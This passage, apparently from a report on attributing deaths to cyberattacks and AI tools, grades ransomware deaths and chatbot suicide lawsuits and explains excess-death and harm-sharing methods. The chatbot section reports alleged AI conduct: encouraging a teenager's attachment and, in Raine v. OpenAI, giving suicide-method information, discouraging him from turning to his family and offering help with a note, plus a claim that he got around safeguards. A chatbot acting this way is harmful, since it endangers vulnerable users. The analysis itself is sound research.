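Two months after the death, the public had an answer from the Cologne prosecutor Markus Hartmann. He told the journalist William Ralston, as quoted in Pressman's *Fact check* (2020), that "the medical condition was the sole cause of the death" and that the delay was "of no relevance to the final outcome". Other accounts make a weaker claim. *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, reports that she "likely would have died anyway". Teichmann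 writes that prosecutors closed the case because they could not prove the causal link with the necessary certainty.

These versions support different grades. If the illness was the sole cause, the attack's role is unlikely at best. If she would probably have died anyway, there was some chance that the hour's delay mattered. A failure to prove the link to the standard of criminal law is compatible with any grade short of "certain". Hartmann's account should carry the most weight because it comes from the office that investigated and addresses the cause directly. The NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test here, because an hour's delay can kill only someone whom prompt treatment would have saved, and on Hartmann's account it would not have saved her.

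Even the simple facts need checking, because the sources disagree. CCDCOE places the Wuppertal hospital 32 kilometres away, while DW gave the distance as roughly 60. Pressman describes the woman as dying during the drive, but in the CCDCOE entry she dies shortly after arrival. Since the case depends on a one-hour delay, someone counting such deaths would want the ambulance log.

The correction also spread more slowly than the original story. Pressman noticed that, days after Ralston's article appeared, Microsoft cited the death in a blog post about the dangers of cyberattacks. Almost four years later, SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, still used the case to introduce the question of whether ransomware kills, without mentioning what the prosecutors had found. A database that recorded the death in September 2020 and never updated the entry would contain the same mistake.

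### Springhill, 2019

Teiranni Kidd gave birth to her daughter, Nicko Silar, at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 17 July 2019, during a ransomware attack. The baby had severe brain injuries. She died nine months later, on 16 April 2020, according to the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy. A counting window of six months from the attack would include the injury but exclude the death. Kidd first sued in 2019, while her daughter was alive, according to Associated Press (2021), though the HIPAA Journal dates the first filing to January 2020. Kidd amended the suit in June 2020.

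Allegedly, the umbilical cord had wrapped around the baby's neck, and the heart monitor should have shown that she was in distress. Schneier's *A Death Due to Ransomware* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation that staff normally followed the readings on a large screen at the nurses' station as well as in the delivery room, and that fewer people were watching during the attack. But SecureWorld reports that staff could not use the fetal monitors at all. If the display in the delivery room still worked, the attack took away the extra monitoring at the nurses' station, and judging the cause of death also requires asking why nobody in the room acted.

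The strongest evidence is a set of text messages, which Schneier also quotes from the *Journal*. The obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, told the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readout, and added, "This was preventable." Her messages are direct testimony about what would have happened without the failure, but she already knew the outcome when she wrote them and had reason to worry about being blamed for it.

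The hospital denied responsibility and contended that any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*. The doctor denied having done anything that hurt the baby. This dispute was about fault, and the attack remains a contributing cause even if the doctor should have taken more care because the screens were down. Kidd's own suit gives a stronger reason to doubt the attack's role, because it also alleges that doctors and nurses failed to carry out several tests before the birth that would have revealed the problem with the cord. If they would have skipped those tests on a normal day too, the baby might have been in the same danger without the attack, though a working screen might still have saved her.

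No court decided any of this. Kidd and the hospital settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, four years and nine months after the birth. Six weeks later, McGee (2024), in *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*, reported that Kidd's lawyers had asked the court to enforce the agreement because, they said, the hospital had not paid. A trial would have required the jury to decide whether the hospital's failures caused the death, but a settlement applies no standard of proof. The four years and nine months is therefore the time to a settlement and can't be counted as the time to a finding.

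### London, 2024

On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood and other samples for hospitals in south-east London. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, and full service did not return until December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). On 25 June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one patient had "died unexpectedly" during the attack.

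Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that the trust's investigation found "a number of contributing factors that led to the patient's death", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The trust withheld the patient's age and date of death for confidentiality, so nobody outside it can work out the exact latency. If "during the cyber attack" covers the whole period until December, the public learned of the death between about six and thirteen months after it happened.

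The Independent reported that the patient died "as a result of" the long wait, but the wait was one of several factors. Someone who coded the death from the newspaper report alone would give the attack too large a role.

"Contributing" is a stronger word than it looks, though, because NHS England tells its investigators to call a factor contributory if the incident would "probably" not have happened without it, which is a but-for test. It also tells them not to rank the factors by importance and not to use the word "cause", because lawyers associate it with blame and philosophers cannot agree on what it means. Such an investigation therefore does not show whether the blood test mattered more than the other factors, and if the trust does not publish the report, the public cannot learn what those factors were.

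NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which governs these investigations, explicitly excludes deciding whether a death was preventable or identifying its cause. The "incident" that would probably not have happened may be the death or an earlier failure in the patient's care. With the phrase "led to the patient's death", the trust therefore claims more than such an investigation is supposed to establish. Coroners must find out how a person died, and they have complained that some hospital safety reports are now inadequate for this purpose, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Anyone grading an English hospital death should look for an inquest as well as the trust's own report.

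The investigators also had some stake in the finding. King's part-owns Synnovis, so it had a reason to play down the attack. It also had a reason to play it up, since a delay caused by criminals is less embarrassing than one caused by its own staff. I would not discount the finding much for either reason, but both should be recorded.

The wider figures for harm from the attack kept changing too. In November 2024 the local health authorities counted five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and no severe cases. By January 2025, data obtained by Bloomberg showed two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 of low harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* gives a total of 170 cases. In Digital Health News' *Cyber security expert calls for public inquiry into Synnovis attack*, Saif Abed, a healthcare cybersecurity consultant, called one death "a total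 underestimate" and said nobody had measured the harm in a standard way. The changing figures support his complaint about measurement, but estimating how many deaths investigators missed would require studies of excess deaths.

NHS England acknowledges that investigators can usually be most certain about factors close to the incident in time or place, such as what an individual did. It is fairly easy to connect a blood test that arrives hours late with a death that night, but harder to connect an AI scan reader's all-clear with a death three years later. An investigator who follows the strongest evidence will therefore tend to attribute the death to the last person who treated the patient.

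### Suicides after long chatbot use

The cause of a death is hardest to judge when the suspect is a chatbot, because the chatbot may have influenced the person over months and the person's own decision comes between the conversation and the death. In about March 2025, Tuovinen searched for such cases and found two known ones in which people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone to suicide. In both, the person who died had reportedly become emotionally attached to the chatbot.

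The first major American lawsuit was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent about ten months using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In the suit, filed in October 2024 against the company, its founders and Google, Garcia alleged that the characters drew him into a sexualised romance, that the makers had designed the product to hold children's attention without proper safeguards, and that shortly before he died, a character urged him to come home to it. The company denied the allegations and argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, ahead of a trial planned for that November.

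In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide that April. He first used it for schoolwork and came to confide in it. His parents say that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help with a suicide note, while OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

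A complaint contains what one side hopes to prove. A judge who refuses to dismiss it, as happened in *Garcia*, assumes for the sake of argument that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A settlement adds little evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents, and a family may accept because it cannot face a trial. Some defences don't concern cause, so a court could accept the free-speech argument without deciding whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

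Suicide almost never has a single cause. Researchers who study a death afterwards usually find several factors, such as depression, earlier attempts, a recent loss or conflict, isolation and access to means. That makes a chatbot's effect hard to isolate, as does the possibility that people turn to one because they are already suicidal. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. In a group this large and at such high risk, some people would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and their last conversations would still look like strong evidence against it in court.

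But an earlier illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. If a boy was already depressed, a chatbot that discouraged him from telling his mother could have kept him from the help most likely to save him. The order of events also matters. A therapist diagnosed Sewell Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had started using Character.AI. The diagnosis alone doesn't show whether his illness was a rival explanation for his death, as the company could argue, or one of the steps by which the product harmed him, as his mother claims.

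Chat logs give investigators a dated record of nearly every word a chatbot wrote to someone who died by suicide. This evidence is valuable, but it can mislead because investigators rarely have such a record for other suspected influences, such as events at school or at home. The chatbot may then look like the strongest influence because it is the best documented. Researchers try to correct for this with a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives and friends and review medical and school records. These interviews can also be biased, since grieving relatives who are suing will remember some things better than others.

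The answer can also depend on the comparison. OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals is relevant when comparing ChatGPT with a properly working chatbot, though a reader of the log would also need to know what ChatGPT wrote between referrals. The point has little bearing on whether Adam Raine would have lived without a chatbot, since he might then have talked to a person or to nobody.

An official finding is possible in such cases. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and depression on social media, some of which the platforms' algorithms had selected for her. In September 2022, almost five years later, a coroner who had heard evidence from Meta and Pinterest executives concluded that she "died from an act of self-harm" while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that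 the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and did not have to decide whether she would have lived if either the depression or the content had been absent.

### Grades for the cases

The grades below apply the adapted scale to each suspected cause's contribution to the death. The grades for the two chatbot cases are based on the lawsuits and the companies' replies up to January 2026. A verdict or expert evidence published since then would be a reason to change them.

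| Case | Suspected cause | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, 2020 | Ransomware attack | Unlikely | The prosecutor found that the illness was the sole cause and that the delay made no difference |
| Springhill, 2019 | Ransomware attack | Possible | The doctor's messages support a specific mechanism, but the case ended without an independent finding, and missed tests may offer a rival explanation |
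| London, 2024 | Ransomware attack | Probable | Investigators with the patient's records named the late blood test as a contributing factor. Whether the patient would otherwise have survived is unassessable from the trust's statement |
| Molly Russell, 2017 | Social media content, partly chosen by algorithms | Probable | A coroner heard evidence from several sides and found a more than minimal contribution. The separate share of the algorithms is less certain |
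| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character.AI chatbot | Possible | The timing and the alleged messages fit, but other causes could explain the death, and the settlement tested neither account |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT | Conditional, provisionally possible | The logs may support a mechanism, but OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began years earlier, and the two sides' pleadings are not findings |

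## Estimating deaths that show only in statistics

We know about each death in that table because somebody suspected a cause and investigated it. But when a patient dies because a nurse could not open a chart during a ransomware attack, the death usually looks like that of any other seriously ill person. Reading more files would not reveal such deaths, so researchers have to compare death rates across many patients. The most thorough attempt for cyberattacks is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026, *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*).

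### Patients who were already in hospital

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, of the University of Minnesota, built a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021. According to an earlier manuscript of their paper, 74 of these attacks hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the list to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The claims show who was in each hospital when the attack began and who left alive.

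They were not certain to find any harm. Neprash told Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, that much American medical care does nothing for patients' health, so a hospital that briefly provided less of it might not hurt anyone.

A ransomware attack changes who comes to the hospital, so the simplest test, comparing deaths in the weeks before an attack with deaths during it, could mislead. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the manuscript, McGlave and colleagues also found 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance and a smaller share of admissions for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis. A hospital that sends its most urgent cases elsewhere could report fewer deaths even if it treated everyone worse.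 The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected the decision to admit them.

These patients are unusual in another way. Sicker people stay longer, so the people in a hospital on any given day are sicker than the people who have recently gone home. To allow for this, the researchers used a method that economists call difference-in-differences, which works in three steps:

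1. At the attacked hospitals, take the death rate of patients who were still there when the attack began, and subtract the death rate of patients whose stay had already ended.
2. Do the same, for the same dates, at hospitals that were working normally.
3. Subtract the gap at the normal hospitals from the gap at the attacked ones. What remains is the estimated effect of the attack.

The gaps in the table below come from the paper's appendix and are not adjusted for patients' age or illnesses. The death rates are invented to make the subtraction easy to follow.

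| | Stay ended before the attack | Still in hospital when it began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hospitals | 3.7% died | 7.7% died | 4.0 points |
| Other hospitals, same dates | 3.3% died | 6.1% died | 2.8 points |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 1.2 points |

After adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and type of admission, Neprash and colleagues estimated that an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the attacked hospitals would have blamed the attack for all 4 points, more than three times as much. The estimate is 1.40 points when the comparison hospitals are ones attacked at least five weeks later. Dividing the two estimates by the average death rate in each sample, about 3.7%, gives the published rises of 34% and 38%.

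The method assumes that, without the attack, the gap at the attacked hospitals would have been the same as the gap elsewhere. Nobody can test that directly, but the researchers checked whether admissions, revenue or death rates in one week predicted an attack in the next, and found that none did. They also excluded from the comparison any hospital in the same local market as an attacked hospital, because it might have been taking that hospital's patients.

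Covid is the most plausible threat to the assumption, since most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021. The manuscript cites documents showing that a large criminal group targeted health care during the pandemic. If criminals tended to strike hospitals just as a local wave of infections was filling them, some of the extra deaths would be due to Covid. The calendar adjustments account for national waves but not for a surge in one city. The check on the week before each attack is reassuring, though it could miss a surge that began in the week of the attack.

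The study measures the harm from ransomware but includes nothing on whether AI played a part in the attacks. On this evidence alone, none of the deaths should be counted as AI harms.

### How much the choice of comparison matters

The published figures differ from those in the manuscript, where McGlave and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with all other general hospitals in the same state but outside the local market. That comparison gave an effect of 0.77 points with a P value of 0.07, meaning that if attacks made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Comparing the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later gave a larger and clearer effect.

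| Version | Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% range | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | All others in the state | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 | 20.7% |
| Manuscript | Attacked later | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 | 36.0% |
| Published | Matched, in the same state | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Published | Attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |

The ranges are calculated from the standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance.

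The researchers had a good reason to switch to matched hospitals. In 2019, 28% of the unmatched hospitals were "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, compared with 7% of the attacked ones. Small rural hospitals may have experienced the pandemic very differently from large urban ones. Matching reduced the 28% only to 20%, so the groups still differed. The researchers also changed the comparison after seeing the first result, which leaves open what other reasonable choices would have given. Matching can't fully explain the higher figures, because the estimate based on hospitals attacked later also rose.

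All four ranges include one extra death per 100 patients, so that figure is safer to remember than 34% or 38%. The result also doesn't come only from the two largest attacks. When Neprash and colleagues left them out, the effect was still 1.15 or 1.26 percentage points, although the range for the smaller figure just includes zero.

If ransomware causes the deaths, worse attacks should cause more of them, and the manuscript has some evidence that they do. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the effect was 1.28 or 1.87 points, a relative rise of 36% to 55%. This is probably the source of the "up to 55%" on the website of ThreatDown, a security company, but the figure applies only to this group of attacks. One weakness of the grouping is that journalists may look harder at a hospital where patients have died. The effect was larger still for Black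 patients, at 2.20 or 2.27 points. The researchers connect this with other studies in which overstretched hospitals did the most harm to patients who already received worse care.

### No clear rise after 30 days

The manuscript also reports deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened, and these showed no similar rise. The estimates were 0.17 and 0.29 points, about a quarter of the effect on deaths in hospital. If an attack kills people in hospital, the extra deaths should also appear in the 30-day figures.

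The 30-day figures are also very imprecise. The first has a 95% range from −0.83 to 1.17 points and the second from −0.77 to 1.35. Both ranges include zero and the full in-hospital effect from the same comparison, so the 30-day figures neither rule out deaths from the attacks nor confirm the in-hospital deaths.

If the difference between the two measures is real, one possible explanation is that an attack might bring forward deaths that were already close, so that a patient who would have died on the twentieth day dies on the eighth. Such a death is a real harm, but a much smaller one than the death of someone who would have recovered. It counts only if the time lost meets the minimum in the coding rules.

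A cyberattack could also change where people die without changing when. Hospitals normally send some dying patients home or to a hospice. If staff can't arrange this because the computers are down, these patients die in hospital instead, and in-hospital mortality rises even though nobody died sooner. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of published studies and social media posts, contains a hint of such delays. One clinician wrote that it took six hours to move a patient to comfort care during an attack. A six-hour delay would rarely change where someone dies, but a delay of several days could.

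The definition of a 30-day death may explain part of the puzzle. The 30 days run from discharge in the manuscript's text but from admission in the notes to its tables. The study includes patients admitted up to five weeks before the attack. If the count starts at admission, a patient who was admitted 33 days before the attack and died on its second day counts as an in-hospital death but not a 30-day death. If it starts at discharge, every in-hospital death should also be a 30-day death, and the lack of a rise in 30-day deaths is harder to explain.

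A better measure would count every death, in or out of hospital, in the 30 and 90 days after the attack. A rise at 30 days that had disappeared by 90 would suggest that the attack mostly hastened deaths that were near. If the rise was still there at 90 days, the attack had probably killed people who would otherwise have lived at least 90 days.

### From percentage points to deaths

To turn an effect into a number of deaths, one multiplies it by the exposure, here the number of patients who were in hospital when an attack began:

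extra deaths = patients exposed × effect in percentage points ÷ 100

Straw and colleagues report that the published paper estimates 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing 69 deaths by 1.27 percentage points, or 76 deaths by 1.40, gives about 5,430 exposed patients, or 33 per hospital. That is plausible for hospitals that each admitted about nine Medicare patients a day.

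An older estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is still cited. Paubox, an email security company, attributes it to a working version of the paper. The arithmetic supports this, since multiplying 5,430 patients by the manuscript's 0.77 and 1.23 percentage points gives 42 and 67. The estimate therefore rose because the researchers now find a larger effect, while the number of patients has hardly changed.

Each pair of numbers gives the results of two comparisons, not a margin of error, and the uncertainty within each comparison is far greater than the difference between the two results. Applying the 95% ranges for the published effects to 5,430 patients gives between about 20 and about 125 deaths. Using the manuscript's 30-day effects instead gives central estimates of only 9 and 16. The most accurate short description is "about 70 extra deaths in hospital, with wide uncertainty", not "ransomware killed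 76 people", which is wrong in several ways.

The total leaves out younger patients with private insurance and older ones who get Medicare through a private plan. The study's data would not include the baby born at Springhill during the 2019 attack, even though its dates cover the attack. The total also doesn't seem to include people who arrived after an attack had begun. For those who came in the first week, McGlave and colleagues found a rise of 0.43 to 0.54 points, but they trust this result less because hospitals were by then turning some patients away.

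Percentage points are better than percentages for this calculation, because the published 34% is easy to misread. It is the 1.27-point increase divided by the average death rate of all the patients in the sample. The patients who were in hospital when the attack began would have had a higher death rate even without it, roughly 6.5%, so for them the increase was about a fifth.

The distinction matters to a family that asks whether the attack killed their relative. A rise of 34% gives an attributable fraction of 0.34 ÷ 1.34, so the attack would account for about one in four deaths among these patients. With the more suitable baseline, the fraction is 1.27 ÷ 7.77, or about one in six. Without evidence from the patient's file, neither fraction could justify grading a particular death above "possible".

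The number of attacks is a poor measure of exposure, because an attack can hit one small hospital or more than 20 large ones. Van Alstin, in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, reports a count based on news coverage and announcements. Applying the result to that count, at about one death per attack, would suggest about 65 more deaths. A better estimate would require the number of patients in those hospitals.

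### Neighbouring hospitals

Patients who can't go to a hospital hit by ransomware usually go to another one nearby. In *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, Abouk and Powell (2024) studied this shift. According to Straw and colleagues' summary, emergency visits fell for a time at the attacked hospitals and rose at nearby ones.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines an attack that disrupted four San Diego hospitals for about four weeks in May 2021. The study used records of 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation. Daily visits rose from 218 in the four weeks before the attack to 251 during it. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the typical wait grew from 21 minutes to 31, and 360 patients left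 without being seen, compared with 158 before. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan.

The study did not measure deaths. It also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from anything else that changed in San Diego that spring. In the four weeks after the hospitals recovered, there were still 239 visits a day, well above the 218 before the attack. If visits were rising steadily anyway, the trend alone would have produced about 229 a day during the attack, and the attack would explain only 22 of the 33 additional daily visits. But patients may instead have kept avoiding the attacked hospitals for a while, in which case the attack may explain all 33. Data from comparable emergency departments in another Californian city would have helped to decide between these explanations.

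Neprash and colleagues looked for a rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals and found no clear one. For patients already in hospitals in the same market, the estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95% range from −0.16 to 0.42. That rules out an effect as large as the one at the attacked hospitals. But neighbouring hospitals may together hold many more patients than the attacked one. If they held three times as many, an effect of 0.42 points, the top of the range, would produce about as many deaths as the attack caused at its target.

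An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near one that was attacked. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. Cardiac arrests are rare, so the study probably had few patients, and the true fall may be smaller. Even a large rise in deaths among such patients would barely change a hospital's overall death rate.

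### Data breaches, WannaCry and the pandemic

Three other groups of studies often appear in arguments about whether cyberattacks kill, and all of them are weaker evidence.

The Vanderbilt University study, as described by Krebs on Security (2019), combined a government list of data breaches with death rates at more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a breach. In the years after a breach, the affected hospitals had up to 36 additional deaths a year per 10,000 heart attacks, and patients with a suspected heart attack waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram. The researchers suspect that the clean-up after a breach is the cause, since changes such as additional login steps could slow staff down.

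Nobody would notice this late harm case by case, because a hospital that treats 100 heart attacks a year would have one additional death roughly every three years. The causal claim is shaky, though. McGlave and colleagues point out that the government's list covers everything from cyberattacks to misplaced laptops, and a lost laptop is unlikely to delay an electrocardiogram. A hospital that loses laptops may simply be badly run, or getting worse, and its heart patients could suffer for the same reason. The study would be more convincing if it recorded which security measures each hospital introduced and when, and showed that the delays began only after that.

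WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in May 2017, infected 34 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found 6% fewer admissions at these trusts that week and no difference in deaths in their emergency departments. But an average trust had only about 0.3 such deaths a day, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the data are compatible with a rise of a third, which is as large as the American effect. Over 34 trusts and seven days, that would be about 24 extra deaths. The study also did not count deaths on wards, and a researcher stopped the attack from spreading within hours, so it is weak evidence about attacks that last a month.

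A different analysis seems to contradict it. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links WannaCry's impact to a hospital mortality index that was 7.3 points higher in 2017. On the usual scale, 100 means that as many patients died as expected. The disruption lasted about a week, so deaths that week would have had to reach nearly five times their normal level to raise the whole year's index by that much. Somebody would have noticed such a rise, so it is much more likely that hospitals with neglected computers had other problems as well.

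The analysis published in 2021 by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, is the least direct. It drew on an attack in late October 2020 that, according to The Verge's *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021), left a group of hospitals in Vermont without electronic records for nearly a month. The article originally said CISA had found excess deaths in Vermont. The editors later corrected it, because CISA had found only signs of strain associated with excess deaths, such as crowded intensive care units. The reasoning is therefore that attacks strain hospitals and that strain is associated with more deaths. The second step is doubtful during a pandemic, because a wave of infections fills intensive care units and kills people at the same time, so crowding and deaths would be linked even if crowding harmed nobody.

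### Applying the method to an AI tool

A ransomware attack is convenient for researchers because the hospital doesn't choose the date. When a hospital chooses to buy an AI scan reader, it may also hire staff or replace scanners that year, so comparing hospitals before and after the purchase would mix the effects of all these changes. A faulty update that the maker sent to some hospitals a few months before others would be a much better test, provided the maker didn't choose the first hospitals because of how they were performing.

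Small effects are a harder problem, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many patients. Even for ransomware, which disrupts almost everyone in a hospital at once, the published range for the effect is still very wide. An AI scan reader that misses one additional tumour in every thousand scans would hardly affect the death rate among all the patients whose scans it read.

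A researcher would do better to study only patients who turned out to have cancer, and to compare how advanced it was when doctors found it. The difference in stage is larger, and it appears years before the deaths. The researcher could then estimate the deaths from known survival rates at each stage. The estimate would depend on data from other patients, but it could reveal an error made in 2023 without a wait until 2026.

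### Hurricane Maria's two death tolls

An estimate of excess deaths has to appear next to any deaths that investigators have identified one by one. The two figures can differ widely, as they did after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. By that December the official death toll was 64. In August 2018 researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with a 95% range from 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted their estimate as the new toll.

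Officials had individually linked each of the 64 deaths to the storm. Power cuts lasted for months, and a person who died because a breathing machine or a dialysis clinic had no electricity could easily have a death certificate that mentioned only lung or kidney disease. The university's researchers compared all deaths, whatever the stated cause, with the number expected from earlier years, and they allowed for the many people who had left the island. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the same number of deaths implies a larger excess. An earlier household survey by a Harvard-led team had estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of 2017, but with a range from 793 to 8,498.

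Adding the two tolls would count people twice. Excess deaths are a net figure, so subtracting one toll from the other, which gives 2,911, does not give the number of victims whom nobody identified. Some of the 64 may have been so ill that they would have died within those months anyway, and the storm may have prevented some deaths, for example by keeping people off the roads.

The excess can be lower than the number of deaths investigators identify. Suppose they link three deaths to a ransomware attack on a hospital. The hospital also cancelled hundreds of operations that month, so two patients who would have died from complications survived. The excess is one death, although the attack killed three people. The excess shows how the hospital's death rate compared with a normal month's, but a regulator who wants to know whom the attack harmed needs the identified deaths.

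An entry for an attack should therefore have separate fields for identified deaths and excess deaths, with no total. The excess deaths field needs a range, the group of patients it covers, the period and the comparison used, because a figure for Medicare patients in hospital doesn't apply to a whole city. For the London attack, the identified deaths field would contain one death. The excess deaths field should read "not estimated", since a blank or a zero would suggest that someone had looked for excess deaths and found none.

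## Dividing one harm among several causes

The London attack has one identified death, but the hospital trust found several contributing factors and didn't say how much each mattered. Full counting doesn't require those shares, but anyone who wants a total that adds up, or wants to know how much harm removing one cause would prevent, has to divide the death somehow. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about how to divide harm this way, often in cases of men who both smoked and worked with asbestos.

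### Shares that exceed 100%

In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published lung cancer death rates for American insulation workers, who handled asbestos. Their study followed 12,051 insulators from 1967 to 1976 and compared them with 73,763 other manual workers (Steenland and Thun, 1986, *Interaction Between Tobacco Smoking and Occupational Exposures in the Causation of Lung Cancer*). The table gives lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year.

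| | Never smoked | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 11.3 | 122.6 |
| Asbestos | 58.4 | 601.6 |

*Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, reprints the same rates in rounded form. Steenland and Thun instead print 120.2 and 590.3 for the smokers. The second figure equals 601.6 minus 11.3, so they may have copied the excess rather than the rate. The difference is too small to affect anything below.

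For the men with both exposures, the attributable fraction (the share of deaths avoided by removing one cause) is:

- asbestos: (601.6 − 122.6) ÷ 601.6 = 80%
- smoking: (601.6 − 58.4) ÷ 601.6 = 90%

The two fractions add up to 170%, and neither is wrong. Of the 601.6 deaths, 11.3 would have happened without either exposure. Asbestos alone adds 47.1 and smoking alone adds 111.3. That leaves 431.9 deaths that needed both. Removing the asbestos would have prevented all 431.9, and so would removing the cigarettes, so these deaths belong in both fractions. (Strictly, 431.9 is the number of men who needed both exposures minus the number for whom either would have been enough. Men in the second group are overdetermined cases and appear in neither fraction.)

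Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit, because each case can have many causes. They give an example from the 1970s, when government scientists suggested that up to 40% of cancer was due to people's work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but the critics were wrong to assume that the shares couldn't add up to more than 100%. It would be the same mistake to argue that AI can't explain much of a harm because understaffing already explains 70% of it.

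Sometimes, though, shares add up to too much because somebody has miscalculated. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The usual formula, applied to one exposure at a time, gives 17% and 38%, or 54% before rounding, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44% of cases. The gap arises because each calculation treats people with the other exposure as if they had the same risk as people with neither. Overlap can't explain it, since nobody has both exposures. As fractions of the true total number of cases, the shares are 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%. An analyst whose shares add up to too much should therefore check whether any cases had both causes.

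### Averaging over the order

Fractional counting requires shares that add up to the whole, and the most principled way to get them is the Shapley division, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each cause's share is the harm it adds when causes are introduced one at a time, starting from none, averaged over every possible order.

With two causes there are only two orders:

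| | Asbestos adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos first, then smoking | 47.1 | 543.2 |
| Smoking first, then asbestos | 479.0 | 111.3 |
| Average | 263 | 327 |

The averages add up to the 590 excess deaths, with 45% attributed to asbestos and 55% to smoking. Epidemiologists call this approach the "average attributable fraction". Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, applied it to the risk factors for cardiovascular disease in an American health survey.

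The method also works for overdetermination. In the benefits office, correcting just the AI tool's mistake or just the clerk's would have changed nothing, so the attributable fraction of each is zero. The Shapley division assigns half the harm to each, because the mistake counted first accounts for all of it, and each mistake is counted first in one of the two possible orders.

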